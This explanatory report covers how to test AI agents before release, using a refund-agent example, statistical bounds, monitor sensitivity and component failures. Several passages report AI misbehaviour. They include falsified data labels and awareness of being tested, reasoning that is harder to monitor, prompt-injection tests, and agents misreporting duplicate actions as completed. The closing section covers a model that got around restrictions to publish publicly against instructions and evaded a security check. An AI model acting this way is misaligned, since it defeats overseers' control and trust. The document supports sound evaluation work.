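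The low kappa therefore doesn't show that either the judge or the gate is unreliable, but it does mean that a "task success" score can include answers a reader would find unacceptable. If the judge was right about all nine, more than a fifth of the accepted answers in this sample were bad.

The follow-up found another gap by having language models play users with a goal. One simulated user asked which option scored highest and then asked the assistant to apply it. The assistant named the right option but, instead of applying it, said the user could configure it in the settings. Of 21 runs of this test, 1 resulted in a promote decision, 13 in a hold and 7 in a rollback. Good results on the question bank did not predict good results on this test. Maiorano's written rule requires every layer of tests to promote a build before release. In practice, only the question bank was connected to the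 automatic gate, and the stricter test with simulated users was advisory.

### Thresholds that depend on the risk

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents. Its readiness guidance sets different minimum sample sizes depending on what happens if the agent is wrong, how often people will use it, whether a person can step in, and who the users are.

| Type of agent | Safety and compliance | Core business | Other capabilities |
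|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk internal tool | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Medium-risk, customer-facing | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| High-risk, regulated or financial | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Safety-critical | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The third row fits the refund agent better than the second. Serving customers might suggest the second row, but Microsoft describes that row as covering recoverable errors, and a mistaken refund may not be recoverable. The shop should choose a row before it sees the scores, because an agent that scores 96% on safety passes under one row and fails under the other.

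Microsoft also sets a target score and a lower score that blocks a launch. In its worked example for a medium-risk support agent, the target for using tools correctly is 90–95%, and anything below 85% blocks the launch. An agent at 86% could therefore launch under "conditional deployment", with its known gaps documented and monitored. If the shop's tests resembled its tickets, that agent would make a wrong tool call in about 280 tasks a day. Microsoft presents these figures as starting points to adjust and offers no data to support them.

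More usefully, it recommends running the full set at least three times and using the average as the baseline, since a variation of up to 5% is normal. Maiorano's results with simulated users show why. On 12 May 2026 the system went through nine runs, with pass rates from 57% to 70%. Seven led to a hold and one to a rollback. The last reached the 70% required for a promote decision, but one more failed scenario would have made it a hold. Engineers were fixing faults at the time, so the improvement may be partly real. But a team that keeps running a variable test until it passes will eventually get a pass even if it improves nothing.

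A gate that accounts for this uncertainty still makes many errors. *AGO AI Quality Gate* simulated builds whose true pass rates had fallen by five percentage points and tested each on 20 to 200 cases. A simple gate, which allowed the score to drop by up to three points, promoted 29% to 42% of these worse builds. The AGO gate, which estimates the probability of a real decline, still promoted 22% to 35%. It also blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged builds or sent them to review.

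### Averaging four scores

Separate minimums leave a manager with a list. Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index, from July 2026, reduces it to one number between 0 and 100. It combines four scores, each on the same scale:

- **Evaluation (E)**: how the agent behaves in tests, including attempts to manipulate it.
- **Context (Q)**: the quality of its instructions, source material, tool descriptions and guardrails.
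- **Compliance (C)**: how well the agent and its documents satisfy the applicable rules.
- **Governance (G)**: how well the organisation can control the agent in operation.

Bousetouane combines them with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the default, this means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root. One agent in the study, a small model on finance tasks with carefully prepared instructions, scored 48, 78, 82 and 78:

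(48 × 78 × 82 × 78)^(1/4) = 23,946,624^(1/4) = 69.95

The arithmetic mean is 71.5. A geometric mean pulls the result toward the lowest score, but here it is only a point and a half lower, even though the agent scored 48 for behaviour. The difference becomes large when a score is close to zero. Another agent scored 2, 28, 55 and 50, which gives an arithmetic mean of 33.75 and a geometric mean of 19.81.

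In the study, an agent needed an index of 65 to be rated "ready with caveats" and 85 to be rated "ready". Suppose the refund agent scores 90 each for context, compliance and governance. If the index were an arithmetic mean, the agent would reach 65 even with a behaviour score of zero. The geometric mean is better because it requires a behaviour score of about 25, but most shops would not want an agent that scores so low on behaviour to handle their money.

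The index therefore has a second stage. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of tool limits or another listed finding triggers a hard block, which caps the index at 64, just below the first threshold. The software also reports the uncapped score, so that engineers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

### Recounting the evidence for the index

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations, combining two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and two levels of preparation. Each configuration's index was calculated from 25 turns of adversarial testing. Each configuration then took a 10-turn exam with different traps, which eight failed and four passed.

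The paper measures how well each score predicts the exam result by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms. A simpler way to calculate the AUC is to compare every failed configuration with every passed one, which here gives 8 × 4 = 32 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the failed configuration has the lower score, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

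The paper publishes the scores for all twelve configurations, so anyone can recompute the AUC. On behaviour alone, the eight configurations that failed scored 2, 3, 48, 50, 51, 51, 52 and 52.04, and the four that passed scored 96, 99, 99 and 99. Every failure scored below every pass, so the AUC is 1.00, although the paper reports 0.80.

| Score used | Pairs in the right order, out of 32 | AUC from the published scores | AUC reported |
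|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | 32 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Context alone | 27 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Geometric mean of behaviour and context | 32 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four | 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Index without the cap | 31.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Index with the cap | 31.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The half point in the last two rows comes from a tie between a failed and a passed configuration, both with an index of 80.00. The cap never changed a score, because all six blocked configurations had an index below 64 before the cap (between 19.81 and 56.78). So the cap can't explain the reported rise from 0.97 to 0.98.

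Bousetouane argues from these figures that behaviour predicts failure only partly and that the other scores improve the prediction. The published scores don't support this, because behaviour predicts the exam perfectly and the full index does very slightly worse. The ablation may have used other data, but the paper doesn't mention any.

The other three scores may still be useful despite the recount. The exam was another round of adversarial questions, much like the tests behind the behaviour score, so it could hardly measure the value of having someone on call at night. Preparation also mattered. In a larger set of 10,000 test turns, the middle model went wrong in 49.79% of turns with weak instructions and 0.54% with the full preparation. But the behaviour score already reflects that difference because it measures the agent with its instructions in place, so adding a separate context score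 counts the same improvement twice.

Even a perfect AUC on twelve configurations would establish little, because the configurations share three models and two kinds of preparation and so are not twelve independent cases. The models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, were already dated by July 2026. An independent test would also be more persuasive, since Bousetouane has a commercial interest in the index.

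With full preparation, the small model's finance and healthcare versions had index scores of 69.95 and 80.00, which made both "ready with caveats". Good documents had raised these averages. Both versions then failed the exam, and in the larger test the small model went wrong in 52.13% of turns even with full preparation. The list of hard blocks includes insufficient capability for the level of risk, but no block applied to either version.

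### When an average hides the problem

The ticket-routing gate in *LLM Readiness Harness* uses an average score but refuses any system that fails on policy compliance, whatever its average. Accuracy alone can hide such a failure. When Maiorano removed the safety constraints, compliance collapsed but routing accuracy rose from 28.3% to 35.0% on customer-support tickets and from 38.3% to 40.0% on IT tickets.

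A milder change better justifies the block. A version designed to change how the system routed tickets gained 7 percentage points in accuracy on customer-support tickets and 3 in overall workflow success, but lost 8 in compliance. The gate rejected this version, although the trade could easily have looked fair in an average score.

The gate rejected all four altered versions in the latest tests, but each contained a deliberate fault. Maiorano did not test a harmless change, so a gate that refused everything would have had the same record. The study also reports results for a more ordinary edit, a second version of the instructions meant to give clearer guidance and a stricter output format. This edit made the system faster. The paper compares the two versions on accuracy, workflow success and speed, but its detailed results show that average compliance also fell by about 8 points on both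 sets of tickets. That drop was as large as the one in the rejected version, even though the edit was intended as an improvement.

The gate also compares each candidate only with the previous version. That version routed 28.3% of customer-support tickets correctly, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies routed 50% correctly on a larger sample. A candidate could therefore pass by being no worse than the previous version, even if it was not good enough to release.

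If a noisy test can block a launch by itself, it will stop good versions too, and staff will soon look for ways around it. To avoid this, *AGO AI Quality Gate* gives each measure one of three roles: it can block the launch, send the case to a person, or only appear in the report. Critical findings on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, always block the launch. A score from an AI judge can at first only send the case to a person. It can block a launch only after the organisation has compared the judge with human labels, preferably on at least 100 cases from the same field.

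The refund agent could follow the same division. A single payment to the wrong account during testing should block the launch, because that error is easy to verify and hard to undo. The tone of its emails can count towards an average score, since tone is a matter of judgement and easy to correct.

### When a result is missing

The readiness harness calculates its score as a weighted average of the measures present, dividing by the total weight of those measures only. It lists missing measures beside the score, but they don't lower it.

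Suppose the refund agent scores 0.90 each on workflow success, faithfulness to its sources, cost and speed. The harness also measures policy compliance and document search, but document search doesn't apply here. With the harness's weights for high-risk releases, the weighted average is 0.90 if nobody tests compliance. If the shop tests it and the agent scores 0.40, the average drops to 0.75, so the shop would get a better score by skipping the test.

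The method is reasonable for measures that don't apply, and people can see what is missing if they read the list beside the score. In Maiorano's experiments, a measure of answer relevance returned no result in any run, and the average left it out. A dashboard that showed only the average would have hidden this gap.

The ProofAgent Index takes the stricter approach. If one of its four scores lacks sufficient evidence, the agent counts as incomplete and a cap blocks release until somebody supplies the evidence. This removes the incentive to skip a test. Entering a zero for the missing score would also stop many launches, but it would lead engineers to look for a fault in the agent when they actually needed to run the test.

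When an AI judge's reply is unreadable, the software in *AGO AI Quality Gate* records an error and sends the case to a person rather than converting the reply into a zero or any other valid score.

An organisation can also have a result and learn almost nothing from it. The same paper tested whether GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, could find answers that their source documents did not support. In 1,200 cases it never returned a badly formed reply, and its explanations were plausible, so a launch file with its scores would have looked complete. But its AUC was 0.603, not far above guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.783 on the same cases, but only 0.620 on legal contracts.

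The refund agent's results of 94%, 96% and ten seconds can't make up for the missing test run against the live payment service. The launch file should list that test as "not run" and name the person who will either arrange it or take responsibility for launching without it.

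## How many clean runs show that a failure is rare?

Suppose somebody runs the missing test, and the refund agent handles 300 tickets against the live payment service without a wrong payment. The agent may be faultless, but an agent that paid wrongly on one in every thousand tickets would also get through 300 cleanly about three times out of four. A clean test can only rule out failure rates high enough that at least one failure would probably have shown up.

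### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This result, called the rule of three, gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so at 2,000 tasks a day the shop could still be making 20 wrong refunds a day.

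The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

Drug researchers have long used this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests and calculates the numbers of runs in the table below. The other columns apply those numbers to the shop.

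| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Wrong refunds still possible at 2,000 tasks a day | Time to collect the runs at 50 tickets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 20 a day | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 a day | 60 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 every five days | About 600 days |

At full volume, the shop would collect 30,000 runs in 15 days, but it would then be testing the agent on all its customers.

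For small samples, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is slightly lower than 3/n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 trials of an automated evaluator and an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The rule of three would give 15%. The evaluator passed because 13.9% was below the 20% tolerance its designers had set in advance.

If one payment went wrong during the test, the shop would need about 473 runs instead of 299 to keep the 1% bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests automated control policies, notes that the required number of runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The shop should therefore decide before the test how many runs to do and how many failures to accept.

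The rarer a failure would be, the less a clean test should also reassure anyone. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model gives harmful replies at a stated rate or at half that rate. If the stated rate is 1%, a clean run through 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the stated rate is 1 in 10,000, the same clean run shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one harmful reply among the 520 would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

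### Long tasks and repeated attempts

The rule of three applies to whole runs, and a low error rate per step can add up to a high error rate per run. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete a 40-step run without an error only 82% of the time (0.995^40). The refund agent might take four steps: read the ticket, look up the order, issue the refund and send the email. At the same error rate per step, 98% of its runs would be free of errors, which leaves about 40 faulty tasks a day.

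This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. An agent that notices a wrong order number and searches again will do better. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical bounds for tasks with several steps and warns that these bounds can change substantially with assumptions that audits don't test. Counting complete runs avoids most of these assumptions.

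An agent is also much less likely to succeed several times in a row than to succeed once. If it succeeds in 90% of tasks and its failures are independent, it gets eight in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9^8). The customer-service benchmark τ-bench measures repeated success on the same task with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k only if the attempts are independent, which they often aren't.

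For example, one agent might fail at random on 10% of all tickets, while another always handles nine kinds of ticket correctly and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. If each agent tries every ticket eight times, the erratic agent gets all eight right on 43% of tickets and the predictable agent on 90%. Once the shop has identified the kind of ticket the predictable agent fails on, it can send those tickets to a clerk, but it can't tell in advance which tickets the erratic agent will fail on.

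Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, using a general-assistant benchmark and 26 tasks from τ-bench. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency stayed low across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, even though accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

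Some later results are more encouraging. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnose the causes of software faults three times per case. Luna succeeded on some attempts but not others in 32–36% of cases, depending on the software around it, and Sol did so in only 7–8%. In November 2026, *ChiProgramBench* still found wide variation on the harder task of reconstructing circuits from experiments on their pins. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, passed both runs on 5 of 18 tasks, and on 7 when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Without that guidance, its two scores on a task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points.

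The shop can measure some of this without knowing the correct answer to every ticket. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. When an agent used much the same tools in the same order each time, it was correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when its sequence varied. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but a consistent agent can still make the same mistake every time.

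Repeated attempts can also favour an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Gray Swan, a security company, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fraudster can likewise keep opening tickets with the shop, so resistance to a single attempt is the wrong measure.

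### When 300 runs are worth fewer

Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs came from 30 tickets, each run ten times. If the agent handles a ticket correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the last nine runs add little. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical results). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If every repeat gives the same result, they count as 30, and the bound is about 10%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula is only an approximation. The shop can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no failures that could cluster. It has to estimate ρ from earlier versions or make a cautious guess.

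Running the same tickets repeatedly is still useful for measuring consistency. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. With more repeats, the shop can measure more precisely how the agent performs on its 30 tickets, but it needs more tickets to learn how the agent will handle next month's customers.

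Published results can leave the failure rate unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report in the card how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts lead to a harmful response, but not how likely any single response to a user is to be harmful.

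Runs can also succeed or fail for a shared reason. If the shop runs all 300 tickets on one quiet afternoon, the payment service may respond quickly every time, so the test provides almost no evidence about timeouts. A bound for all tickets also doesn't apply to each kind of ticket. If only 30 of the customers had several orders, the bound on the failure rate for those customers is about 10%, even if all 300 runs were clean.

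If a human tester tries to trick the agent a hundred times, learning from each reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would require another tester to start again without knowing what the first had learned. A hundred unsuccessful attempts may be good evidence that the agent resists attack, but 3/100 is the wrong way to calculate how good that evidence is.

Retesting after a fix also weakens the evidence. If three of the 300 tickets fail and engineers change the instructions until all 300 pass, they have fitted the agent to those tickets. They need fresh tickets to find out whether the fix works on others. Even then, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of handling 300 fresh tickets without a failure. If the engineers make 14 ineffective changes and test each on a new set of 300, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50%. A record of every test,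 including the failed ones, would show how many attempts they made before one passed.

Reporting only the best attempt has a similar effect. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, one setup with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases. Reporting only the 76% would make the setup look better than it was in a typical pass. For refunds, the best of three attempts is nearly meaningless, because the customer gets only one attempt and the shop may have to pay for all three.

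Allowing many attempts is more appropriate when testers want to know whether a model can do something at all. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. Anthropic's result counted challenges with up to 30 attempts each, while OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Neither figure can be used directly in a formula for independent trials. A reported "0%" with no number of runs is even less usable, because it may be rounded and gives no n to divide by.

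### OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, once with Astra and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

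The counts below come from the system card, and the intervals and bounds are calculated from them.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 | 73 |
| Share of tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| 95% interval for that share | 0.043–0.088% | 0.106–0.169% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound for severity 4 | About 1 in 18,000 | About 1 in 18,000 |

The difference between 34 and 73 flags is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The best estimate is that Astra received 53% fewer flags, with a plausible range of roughly 30% to 70%. The zero at severity 4 is less informative, because the replay can't rule out failures rarer than one in 18,000 tasks. At the shop's volume, a failure at that rate would occur about every nine days. Astra and Sol both scored zero, so this result gives no reason to prefer Astra.

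These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but the tasks all came from one company's staff. If they came in groups of 25, each from a single project, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 54,218 tasks would provide only as much information as about 16,000 independent ones. The bound for severity 4 would then be about 1 in 5,300.

OpenAI says the replay is most useful for judging risk inside the company, because outside users do different work. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8%. When the company excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

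Other errors may be larger than sampling error here. The upper end of Astra's interval is only 1.4 times the observed rate, whereas Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Replaying more tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct that kind of error.

A much larger sample of one situation has the same weakness. The system card also reports tests by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It falsified none in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rule of three puts the falsification rate in the second set of runs below about 1 in 6,700, but only for that task with those instructions. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised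 that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

### Failures that the monitor misses

Zero flags can also mean that the audit missed failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no side effects. Williams and colleagues similarly split coverage into two problems, replaying enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

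If a monitor catches a share s of the real failures, the bound after a clean test becomes 3/(s × n). The values of s below are invented, because the monitor's sensitivity to severity-4 behaviour in ordinary work is unknown. OpenAI says that only false alarms and synthetic tests of the monitor have triggered this level.

| Share of real failures caught | Upper bound after zero flags in 54,218 tasks |
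|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0% | No bound |

The true number of cases could be higher or lower than the 34 flagged. If every flag is correct but the monitor misses half the real cases, there were about 68. If the monitor catches every real case but half its flags are false alarms, there were 17. The interval in the earlier table doesn't account for either kind of error.

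Comparing two models cancels out some of this uncertainty if the monitor works equally well on both, which is doubtful here. The monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's reasoning generally revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 40% of Astra's. The real numbers would then be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the apparent halving would almost disappear. Nothing in the system card shows that the gap is this large, but Astra's lower count could partly reflect that it is harder to monitor.

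The shop could measure its own checks more directly by planting 100 wrong payments in a test copy of its records and counting how many the checking program finds. If the program finds 60, then 300 runs with no reported failure support an upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate, assuming real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Some systems need failure rates too low to demonstrate through testing alone, even with a perfect monitor and a representative sample. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

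Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of getting around the problem by writing several versions of a program and letting them vote. The calculated failure rate is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing. The same problem arises when one agent checks another's refunds, particularly if both use the same model.

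Measurement is still useful at ordinary failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, says statistical methods don't suit all software but are valuable for managing risk where they do. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand can reasonably test for that rate. A shop that needs fewer than one in a million would need 3 million clean runs. That is more than four years of its normal work, and the agent would certainly have changed in that time.

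Showing lower failure rates requires another kind of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes a theory that combines failure-free operation with confidence that the software contains no faults. Software without faults never fails, so the chance that it completes any number of future tasks without failing is at least the probability that it is fault-free. That confidence comes from how engineers build and check the software. For the most critical aircraft software, the relevant standard sets 71 objectives for this work.

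Nobody could plausibly claim that a language model is free of faults. But the shop could come close to making that claim about the payment service's £50 limit, because an engineer can read the few lines of code behind it and test every branch.

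## Why can every part pass and the whole agent still fail?

Suppose an engineer tests every branch of the £50 limit and finds no fault. A customer then writes that one of the three lamps in her £90 order arrived broken. The refund agent looks up the order, correctly works out that the shop owes her £30, and sends a refund request. The payment service pays her, but the network loses the service's reply. After thirty seconds the refund tool reports a timeout, the agent sends the request again, and the customer receives another £30.

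Each part worked as it had in its own test. The refund tool paid valid requests, the retry rule resent the request after a timeout, and the permission check allowed both payments because each was below £50. The agent then told the customer that it had issued her £30 refund, and she had little reason to report the second payment.

### A test for lost replies

Engineers could have found this fault in an afternoon by connecting the agent to the payment supplier's test copy, letting a refund go through, discarding the reply, letting the agent carry on, and counting the payments in the supplier's records. Causing a fault on purpose like this is called fault injection. Waiting for the fault to occur by itself takes far longer. If the network loses one reply in 5,000, a test of 300 live refunds has only about a 6% chance of including a lost reply. At 2,000 refunds a day, the shop would lose a reply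 every two and a half days on average.

An agent that checks the payment records before trying again can still pay twice, because the first request may still be on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services where chosen actions went wrong in chosen ways, and counted duplicates from a record of what each service had really done. When only the reply went missing, the strongest models, which had been told to do everything exactly once, repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the same models checked, found nothing, tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li caused the faults deliberately, so these percentages don't show how often duplicates occur in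 ordinary use.

Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem by itself. When a request times out, the service may never have received it, or may still carry it out after a delay. Until the payment appears in the records, the agent can't tell which happened. If the agent always completes the refund within a time T when the request never arrived, it must send a second request by then, and it will also send one when the first payment is merely late. Payments also take some time, λ, to appear in the records, so any delay longer than T + λ produces two payments. Waiting helps only if the shop knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

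A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service recognises the label and returns the original result instead of paying again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out the consequences of each choice when a request has timed out and the records show nothing. Their tasks come from software projects, but the same logic gives these results for a refund:

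| What happened to the first request | Agent retries without the original key | Agent retries with the original key | Agent doesn't retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 1 payment | 1 payment | No payment |
| It is still in progress | 2 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |
| It succeeded, but the records lag | 2 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |

The agent can't tell which row applies. If the first request really failed, an unprotected retry gives the right result. The shop's retry rule would therefore pass a test in which the payment service simply fails.

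For keys to work, the agent also has to use them properly. When every action in Li's services accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In the runs that still had duplicates, the agent had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key on the retry.

Liu and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can lead a model to choose the wrong key. Their prompts gave the valid key and sometimes also showed an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna did so in only 10. In the other 30, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Two other OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. A test of the payment service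 alone would miss this weakness, because the service would still recognise a repeated key.

The refund tool can create the key from the ticket number and the item, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the model for it. In Li's study, agents did everything exactly once in 99% of runs when every action had a key and software attached the keys automatically. Software that resent failed requests without telling the model cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, although automatic retrying looks sensible on its own.

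The shop's risk also depends on its supplier. In Li's simulation, refunding the same charge a second time has no effect. But a supplier that allows several partial refunds on one order can't tell that the second £30 refund is a mistake.

### The assumptions behind a component check

A component check usually shows that a part works as long as the parts around it behave in certain ways. In formal descriptions of software, the condition is called an assumption and the result is called a guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that must issue refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming another service supplies valid authorisation information. If that service supplies last year's limit, a test of the agent alone can still pass.

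Writing A for an assumption and G for a guarantee, tests of n parts establish:

if A₁ then G₁, if A₂ then G₂, … , if Aₙ then Gₙ

For a claim about the whole agent to hold, the parts' assumptions must also be true when the parts run together, and their guarantees must together imply the claim. Neither condition held in the case of the broken lamp. The retry rule relied on the false assumption that a timeout means no money has moved, and no part guaranteed that a customer would receive only one payment. Multiplying the parts' pass rates would not reveal the problem. If three parts each pass 100% of their tests, the product is 100%, yet a lost reply can still lead to a double payment.

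Engineers can often design ordinary software so that each part guarantees what the next part assumes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes this approach and argues that it doesn't transfer directly to agents, because their specifications are natural-language instructions and their behaviour varies from run to run. "Refund the customer if the item arrived damaged" has no exact meaning that a program could check, and the agent may apply it differently to two similar tickets.

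*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, two of which together make the third, forbidden one possible. At the shop, one agent might be able to read customers' addresses but not contact anyone, while another can email anyone but not read customer data. If they can exchange notes, they could send one customer's address to another customer. The theorem shows that testing parts separately can't guarantee in general that they are safe together, but it doesn't predict whether a particular pair will fail, or how often.

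Sometimes the untested assumption is simply that the parts are connected. In UpSquad's *Agent Runtime Wave 1 MVP* (2026), an automated reviewer rejected a release of software for running agents, even though it described the components as well designed and strongly tested. The code to connect them was missing, so no user could start a session or send a message. Of 71 requirements, the reviewer counted about 25 as built and tested but unreachable, and only about 10 as built, tested and connected. It couldn't run the tests itself, so these findings come from reading the code. One attempt at a complete run would have exposed this gap, whereas the refund agent fails only when a reply goes missing.

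### Four sources of failure

Interactions between parts are one of four reasons why an agent can fail after its parts have passed.

| Source of failure | How it could happen at the shop | A test or check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts interact badly | The retry rule resends a refund that the customer has already received | Discard the reply after a payment and count the payments |
| Allowed steps add up to a forbidden result | The agent makes three refunds of £40 on one ticket, each below the limit | Check the total over the whole run |
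| The test left out a condition | Payments take two minutes to appear in the records on busy days | Repeat the runs with delays, heavy load and long conversations |
| Something changes after the test | The supplier shortens the time for which it remembers keys | Compare the two versions and retest whatever depends on the change |

Liu and colleagues assume that the service stores a key for 24 hours. If the shop's supplier shortened that period to one hour, a retry the next morning would pay the customer twice, but a test that retries within a minute would still pass.

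### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused and later restored access to a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical claim about distances between points. During limited use inside the company, monitoring revealed unwanted actions that the existing pre-release tests had missed.

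One of these happened during an internal evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A restriction should have kept it from reaching outside systems, but after about an hour it found a way around it and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries used it.

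Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions. This probably made the restrictions look stronger than they were, because a test in which the model gives up can't distinguish a strong restriction from a weak one. The old results were reassuring only on the assumption that the model would stop, which no longer held for a more persistent model.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, the model took a series of steps to get around the check, and it openly stated this purpose to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI uses the case to argue that controls on individual actions are not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

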